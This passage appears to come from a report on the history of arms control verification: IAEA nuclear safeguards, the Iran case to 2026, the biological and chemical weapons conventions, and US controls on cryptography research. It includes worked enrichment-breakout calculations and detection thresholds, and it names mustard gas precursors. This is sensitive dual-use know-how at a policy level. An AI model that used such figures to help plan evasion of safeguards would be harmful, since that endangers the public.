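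Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera over a storage pond records any movement of fuel. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and as long as it holds, inspectors do not need to measure everything again.

The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for waste.

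| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The time limits are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Critics consider the quantities too large, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and later designs can use less.

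### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90% comes at the beginning, so reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than it appears from these percentages.

A modern plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Each one separates the isotopes slightly and passes its output to the next. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For a weight F of feed with a share f of uranium-235, a product P with share p, and a waste stream T ("tails") with share t:

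work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t), and T = F − P

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves tails of 0.3%. It needs 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 218 kg of feed, and discards about 217 kg as tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units.

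If the plant stops at 5% on the way, it has about 19.1 kg of reactor-grade uranium. The same formula gives 7.2 units for each kilogram, or about 137 in all, which is 71% of the total. The share is this large because the centrifuges remove most of the unwanted uranium early. They remove 199 kg of the original 218 kg to reach 5%, and only another 18 kg to go from there to 90%.

The next table applies this to one significant quantity, 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. It assumes a plant that does 5,000 units of work a year, roughly the capacity Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear deal.

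| Starting material | Amount needed | Share of work already done | Work left, in units | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 13 months |
| 5% uranium | 530 kg | 71% | 1,540 | 16 weeks |
| 20% uranium | 127 kg | 90% | 510 | 5 weeks |
| 60% uranium | 42 kg | 98% | 126 | 9 days |

These times leave out the days or weeks needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the months a state might need to build a bomb from the material. But they show why diplomats argue about both the level of enrichment and the size of the stock. A government with enough 60% uranium could finish enriching it well within the IAEA's one-month detection goal, and would have broken no treaty limit up to that point.

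Commercial enrichment plants are also very large by military standards. A big power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 5% uranium-235 takes around 144,000 separative work units. The centrifuges that supply one such reactor could instead make enough material for about 27 bombs a year from natural uranium. They could still do this even if inspectors confirm that the plant makes only reactor fuel.

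### India, Iraq and the states that stopped short

India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, using heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use it peacefully. India said it had kept the promise because the explosion was a peaceful experiment. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds today, because both superpowers were studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing gas. The NPT's drafters had foreseen the argument and banned other nuclear explosive devices along with weapons, but India had not signed the treaty. The main supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions.

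Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its case exposed a different weakness. IAEA inspectors checked only declared material at agreed points. They visited the research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order, but never saw the enrichment work in other buildings on the same site and at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya. Iraqi scientists were using large electromagnets, a method the Americans had developed in the Second World War and later largely described in print. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to take the uranium from its safeguarded fuel and make one bomb, counting on the interval between inspections to avoid detection. The war of 1991 ended both efforts, and UN inspectors then found the hidden plants.

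In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. Governments that accept it also declare their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, normally at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The host may cover equipment that would reveal commercial secrets. Since no inspector can search a whole country, the IAEA still depends partly on tips from national intelligence services.

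In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study written partly to see whether similar methods could work for AI chips, Baker (2023) found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force. Under the older system, inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although other governments discovered the programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before they produced a weapon. The newer record is encouraging, but a successful secret programme would not appear in it, and a government with something to hide can refuse the protocol.

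Detection did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors found that samples of its plutonium did not match the amount it had declared. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments did not find an effective response in the fourteen years between the discovery and the test.

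Many more states could have built a bomb and did not. Japan has a commercial enrichment plant and holds between 8 and 9 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, about a thousand significant quantities. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium. Inspectors can confirm that these countries have diverted nothing, which helps each government reassure its neighbours. But American protection, public opinion and the consequences of being found out probably do more than inspections to keep these countries from building a bomb.

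### Why governments let inspectors in

The NPT's inspection regime is far more intrusive than anything governments accepted for chemicals or aircraft between the wars. One reason is that inspectors do not have to watch a whole economy. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both come from a small number of specialised plants. The world has a little over 400 power reactors in about thirty countries, and only around a dozen countries enrich uranium.

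The nuclear industry is also narrow. Vaynman and Volpe classify the civilian and military forms of its technology as hard to tell apart, but its uses as "niche." This narrowness limits the disclosure problem, because inspecting a reactor reveals very little about a country's tanks or steel mills.

In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass on trade secrets and that companies in the nuclear-weapon states would escape inspection. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors, and negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and had them rely on instruments where possible. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed on rules for brief, short-notice visits to centrifuge halls. These limits helped make inspection acceptable, but the restriction to declared points also made it easier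 for Iraq to hide its weapons programme.

Pressure from the great powers also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a West German bomb or a dozen new nuclear states in 1968. Suppliers could withhold reactors and fuel from countries that refused safeguards. In the 1970s the United States also used South Korea's and Taiwan's reliance on it for defence to stop work there that could have led to weapons. Governments that accepted inspection kept their power stations, so they gave up little civilian benefit. The case of Iran shows that these controls depended heavily on agreement among the great powers.

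### Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, reduced its stock of enriched uranium, removed most of its working centrifuges, and accepted closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The six powers wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

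The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed the cameras installed under the deal in June 2022. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors then lost track of how many centrifuges and parts Iran was making, and they will not be able to reconstruct the record.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That is 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The stock would fill less than 150 litres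 as a solid compound. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of it is still at one site, but nobody outside Iran has measured the uranium since the attack.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew, but they also left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium. To calculate how much is missing, inspectors need a figure for the closing stock, which Iran has not provided. Even if they returned, they would struggle to tell uranium buried under rubble from uranium that had been removed. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never entered. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes growing concern about it at the IAEA. Outside estimates put Iran's newer centrifuges at about 5 units of enrichment work a year each, so a small plant with 170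 of them could enrich enough uranium from 60% to 90% for one bomb in less than two months.

There is no public evidence that Iran is doing this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, but could not confirm that the programme was peaceful. Inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the IAEA said that it could not rule out a diversion of declared material.

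Iran says the attacks prevent monitoring. The United States has been at war with it again since 28 February 2026, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iranian officials told the IAEA they could not discuss monitoring under military threat. The disclosure problem is severe here because a truthful list of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran is stalling. Their statement, quoted in The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026), cites Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran has a real reason to fear disclosure, but its refusal would also suit a government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

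The dispute contributed to the failure of the NPT's five-yearly review, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. It was the third review in a row to end without an agreed document. The final draft said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Americans insisted on keeping that sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that drafters had by then also cut their criticism of North Korea and a direct call for new American-Russian arms talks. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The failure changed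 no member's legal obligations, but it showed that the members could no longer agree even on a weakened text.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto council action. In 2006 the council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to take any such step now. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider settlement.

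Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in early December 2026. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that bills to leave the treaty were before parliament, and that the head of its security committee promised to pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw. Iran would have to give three months' notice, after which the treaty would no longer require it to account to the IAEA for its uranium.

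## 1972 to today: biological and chemical weapons defined by purpose

Nuclear inspectors can track two scarce materials, but there is no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, because factories make chlorine by the million tonnes and bacteria multiply by themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, also ban possession. Both let civilians keep dangerous substances but forbid anyone to hold them for a hostile purpose.

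### The general purpose criterion

Specialists call this kind of rule a general purpose criterion. It defines a weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance rather than by the substance itself.

Members of the biological treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs words it in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against it. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

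OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic one. Even alcohol, which German dye works used as a starting material for mustard gas, would therefore count as a weapon if somebody bought it to make the gas.

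The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, medicine and research
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but prohibits armies from using it as a method of warfare.

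The owner of a chemical or toxin must have a permitted purpose and hold only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water company with 50 tonnes of chlorine meets both conditions. An army that plans to release the same chlorine over a town fails the first. A clinic with a kilogram of botulinum toxin fails the second, whatever its staff intend, because doctors inject the toxin in billionths of a gram.

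Since neither treaty defines its weapons by a list, both cover substances that nobody has invented yet. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the chemical weapons treaty's inspection lists did not include them until June 2020. The Novichok that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was still a chemical weapon under the treaty. Epibatidine, a poison first found in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog and later studied as a painkiller, is still not on the lists. But according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026), the European Union imposed sanctions in July 2026 on six Russians for their part in developing chemical weapons, including epibatidine.

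Because the definition is so broad, an accuser must prove intent. Inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions, so they have to infer them from the types and quantities of material involved. This sometimes works. UN inspectors in Iraq, who had sweeping powers after the 1991 war, discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons.

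The quantity of germs in a freezer tells an inspector much less. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle turn one gram of itself into a tonne in ten hours:

1 g × 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 g

Real fermenters take longer, but a government can still grow the agent it needs instead of keeping a stockpile. Defensive research adds to the ambiguity, because a laboratory needs some of the agent to test a vaccine or a gas mask.

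### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, after talks covering both chemical and biological weapons had stalled. British officials did not think anyone could verify such a ban, but they considered it worth having. President Richard Nixon renounced the American biological programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the treaty took effect in 1975 without them. It had 189 members by May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a series of reports by the British analyst Richard Guthrie.

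A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The council's five permanent members can each veto an investigation. One of them is Russia, whose predecessor, the Soviet Union, ran the largest violation on record. Only Russia has ever requested an investigation. In 2022 it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the council rejected its draft resolution with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

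### The Soviet programme

In 1973 and 1974, while the Soviet Union was preparing to ratify the treaty, its leaders created a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It made vaccines and antibiotics, and its institutes published ordinary research. It also worked with the military to develop plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Former officials said the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

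Biopreparat gave the programme a cover story for almost everything it needed, because a pharmaceutical institute has an obvious use for fermenters, freeze-dryers, animal houses and microbiologists. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a plant with 20,000-litre fermenters stood beside a civilian factory. The plant's former director, Ken Alibek, said it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if Moscow had ordered it. Much of the Soviet capacity was held on standby in this way. The Soviet government had deliberately built, and disguised as civilian industry, the kind of reserve that Lefebure feared Germany had acquired by accident through its dye works.

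Other governments had hints. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. In 1992 and 1993 an American-led team finally mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

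Wasil and colleagues note that defectors did more than any treaty procedure to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991 and saw equipment far beyond any civilian need, but their hosts restricted what they could examine. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended by the mid-1990s, before any Westerner had entered the Russian military laboratories. Supporters of inspection can point out that the 1991 visitors quickly saw that something was wrong, while sceptics can answer that the visitors knew where to go because of Pasechnik and still did not obtain proof.

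### The attempt to add verification

The revelations from Russia and Iraq led the treaty's members to reconsider verification. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite images, reviews of scientific publications, interviews and on-site sampling. They concluded that no measure would be enough by itself but some combinations could help separate permitted from forbidden work.

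Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By March 2001 the Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain other facilities, such as some vaccine plants. A new organisation would make short visits to randomly selected declared sites and could investigate suspected violations anywhere. Several countries had held practice visits to laboratories and drug plants, and generally reported that the hosts could protect their secrets.

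On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that rewording could not fix it. He argued that visits to declared sites would not catch violators, who would work elsewhere. He said the visits would instead expose American biodefence work and the trade secrets of the world's largest biotechnology industry. He also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

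Supporters replied that the protocol was not meant to find every hidden laboratory. Biopreparat had used declared civilian institutes as its cover, and a government that could no longer do this would have to build in secret, at greater cost and with more risk of a leak. Supporters also pointed out that the draft let hosts decide how much visitors saw, and that the chemical industry already followed stricter rules. European governments that applied the same export controls as the United States were willing to finish the talks on the basis of the draft. Critics in the United States added that American negotiators had helped weaken the provisions for visits and were now complaining that the draft was weak.

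Mahley was probably right that random visits would rarely have caught a small, careful programme. But he was comparing the protocol with reliable verification, when the actual alternative was no verification at all. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information, but military secrecy probably mattered as much. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon team had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on open sale, to learn whether intelligence agencies would notice such a plant. The team made only harmless bacteria. The project supported Mahley's point that such a plant is easy to hide, but it was also the sort of work that other governments would have questioned if inspectors had found it.

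### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The talks stopped at the end of 2001, and verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept.

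By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as another deep dispute. Importing countries want easier access to equipment for peaceful work, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's tenth session, the last before it reports to a review conference in 2027, for 7 to 11 December 2026.

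Even if members agreed on the full draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It would set up one body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. Members do not yet agree on what they would verify. In February the United States proposed focusing verification on the bans and the duty to destroy weapons, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Other delegations wanted to include the promise to share technology for peaceful purposes. In August they reached a compromise based on the treaty's definition of what it forbids.

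The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. The general purpose criterion already prohibits making such a virus as a weapon. Governments still have no inspectors to send to a laboratory they suspect of doing so, and they are more likely to rely on rules about dangerous research, which apply within individual countries.

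### How the chemical treaty divides up an industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. An inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that they comply. No inspectorate could examine every toxic chemical and precursor that the definition covers, so the negotiators added three lists, or schedules, of chemicals for inspectors to focus on. The schedules do not determine what is illegal, so a company may lawfully hold a listed chemical, and an unlisted one can be a weapon.

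According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states developed or used mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 lists less common industrial chemicals that pose a significant risk, and Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A fourth category covers factories that make other organic chemicals, because much of their equipment could also make weapons.

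| Category | Examples | A site declares its work above | Routine inspection is possible above | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g a year in a research laboratory | Every declared site | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2, most precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 24 hours |
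| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many dyes, drugs and solvents | 200 tonnes a year in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | 24 hours |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. It does not treat a factory as a weapons plant if the factory makes a Schedule 1 chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, keeps it to no more than 3% of output, and is subject to declaration and inspection.

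Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold because many chemical weapons contain at least one of these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as many oil refineries, are exempt from the rules on unscheduled chemicals.

The treaty also limits how often inspectors can come. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together, the yearly maximum for one country is the lower of two numbers:

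20, or 3 + 5% of the sites it has declared

A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit reaches its ceiling of 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 1,500 sites can also receive no more than 20. If the OPCW used the full allowance and chose sites evenly, it would inspect each site about once every 75 years in the country with 1,500 sites, and once every 12 or 13 years in the country with 100. The ceiling limits the burden on large chemical industries, but it also makes inspections of each site least frequent in the countries with the most factories among which a violation could be hidden.

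### What a thiodiglycol plant must show

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes that can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of it. He later said he had thought it was for textiles. Because the chemical has civilian uses, the court in The Hague that convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005 had to decide what he knew about how Iraq would use it.

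Suppose a factory now makes 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, mostly for ink manufacturers. Within 90 days of the end of each year, its government must tell the OPCW where the site is, who owns it, what each relevant plant does and how much it can produce. It must also report how much thiodiglycol the site made, used and sold that year, for what purposes, and where any exports went. At least 60 days before the next year begins, it must send a forecast for that year. If the factory later decides to make an extra batch, the government must report it five days before the work starts.

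The plant exceeds the 10-tonne threshold, so inspectors can visit with 48 hours' notice. They may inspect the delivery areas for raw materials, the feed pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They also check the plant's records, roughly as nuclear inspectors do. If the plant began the year with 4 tonnes, made 60, sold 52 and used 5, it should have 7 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 5, they will ask what happened to the other 2 tonnes, which are enough to make over 2 tonnes of mustard gas.

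Inspectors can also take samples to check whether the plant has made mustard gas or any other undeclared scheduled chemical. Their software can compare a sample with a library of scheduled chemicals and report only the matches, so the company need not reveal what else it makes. Modern instruments thus allow a narrower test than the one Lefebure expected to expose a factory's secrets.

An ink manufacturer that processes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year makes the same declarations. The ink itself is usually exempt from declaration, because members agreed to exempt mixtures containing 30% or less by weight of a Schedule 2 precursor such as thiodiglycol. Since April 2000, the manufacturer has not been allowed to export thiodiglycol to any country outside the treaty.

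### Managed access and challenge inspection

Routine inspectors go only to sites that governments have declared. To cover other sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Nationals of the accusing and accused countries cannot be on the team.

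A power this broad would create a severe disclosure problem if managed access did not protect the host. British officials worked out managed access in practice inspections of their own military sites in the late 1980s. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals. If it does not want inspectors to enter every room, it can have them pick a number of rooms at random. If it keeps them out of somewhere, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals can use the same rules during routine visits.

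No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Governments have used gentler procedures instead. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse the nerve agent but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it becomes less credible each year that nobody requests one.

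### What the inspections have achieved

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. OPCW inspectors watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished last, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. A biological inspectorate might never oversee destruction on this scale, because a biological weapons programme need not keep large stocks.

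The OPCW plans about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, roughly 170 of them at plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Nearly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so it inspects about one in twenty each year. As far as is publicly known, these inspections have found mistakes in declarations but no weapons programme. Factories have therefore kept their products and markets, with only some paperwork and an occasional visit. It is hard to tell whether the inspections prevented cheating or whether nobody would have used a declared factory to cheat anyway.

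Syria showed the limits of the system. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. From 2014 its forces dropped chlorine from helicopters on rebel-held towns. UN and OPCW investigators attributed several of these attacks to the government, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Syria and its ally Russia denied that the government was responsible.

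Chlorine is on none of the schedules because the world needs it to treat water and make plastics. Syria had no duty to declare its ordinary stocks, and routine inspectors would not have asked about them. The chlorine became a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion when somebody decided to put it in a bomb, and investigators could prove this only after the attacks. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government has since let inspectors search for chemical weapons he had not declared.

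### Why only one treaty has inspectors

Technology explains part of the difference. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, and the more convenient ways to make them use a fairly short list of precursors. A biological programme can start with a vial, use vaccine-plant equipment and sterilise the equipment afterwards. But Iraq's growth medium shows that biological inspectors can find evidence if they have enough access, and Syria's chlorine shows that some chemical weapons are as hard to detect in advance as any biological weapon. The technology makes biological inspection less reliable, so it should not be trusted too much, but it may still be worth having.

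Military value helps explain why the United States accepted a ban on biological weapons in 1972 that it could not check. It had already decided that it could do without these weapons, so it risked little. In the 1980s, by contrast, Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran, and both superpowers had tens of thousands of tonnes of them. Neither superpower wanted to destroy its stocks without watching the other do the same. Military value does not explain why the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001, when it was well known that the Soviet leadership had valued them highly.

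Industry's position fits the 1990s better. American chemical manufacturers wanted to repair a reputation damaged by poison gas and industrial accidents. They advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty in 1997. They also had a commercial motive. If the United States had stayed out, the treaty's ban on trade with non-members would have cut them off from customers abroad, and they estimated that this put up to $600 million a year in sales at risk. Drug companies faced no such loss over the biological protocol. They worried that one swab from a fermenter could give a competitor a valuable strain, and Russian visits to Pfizer plants in 1994 had left a bad impression. Yet many drug factories already admitted chemical inspectors because they made organic compounds in quantity, so the companies could evidently accept inspection when their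 government wanted it.

Politics decided the timing of both the chemical treaty and the biological protocol. In 1984 the United States proposed chemical inspections at any time and in any place, probably expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987, and by 1991 the United States was asking for more protection for its own secrets. The end of the Cold War made it possible to complete the chemical treaty before the political mood changed. The biological protocol reached its final stage under George W. Bush, whose administration distrusted agreements of this kind and was also preparing to leave a treaty on missile defence. Even the chemical treaty came close to the limit of what American politicians would accept. The 1998 US law that put it into effect allows the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, although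 the treaty gives no member that right.

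## 1975 to today: restricting research and publication

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from making biological weapons, but most of the research that could lead to them remains lawful. If a government waits for a weapon to appear before acting, the knowledge behind it may already have spread. The United States has tried to act earlier in two fields, cryptography and the life sciences, by controlling what scientists study, publish and send abroad.

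### Cryptography leaves the secret agencies

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, employed most of the country's expert cryptographers. Then banks and computer firms began to need encryption, and a few university researchers began studying cryptography. In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund such work. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for the idea, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Two NSA officials visited the foundation in May 1977, and a programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review but did not agree to treat an unexplained objection as decisive.

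By then the most important result was in print. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Both start from the same two public numbers, here 5 and 23. Each then picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. If the secrets are 4 and 3:

first person sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4, second person sends 5³ mod 23 = 10

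first person computes 10⁴ mod 23 = 18, second person computes 4³ mod 23 = 18

Both now hold the key 18, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could find the secrets in this small example by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when the prime number has many hundreds of digits. Any competent programmer could use the method after reading the paper. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, but the Stanford group still found them independently.

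In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing in his own name, warned an engineering society that its authors might break arms export law by presenting cryptography at international meetings. According to Stanford Magazine, the NSA expected open research to hamper its interception of foreign messages, while the researchers expected that a society dependent on computers would need protection of its own. Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October to shield them from legal trouble, and the government prosecuted nobody.

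Officials also used a law that lets the government keep patent applications secret. In 1978 they imposed secrecy orders on two civilian encryption inventions, then lifted both within months after protests. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, publicly warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage American intelligence (preserved by MIT CSAIL). The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy and public cryptography in one report.

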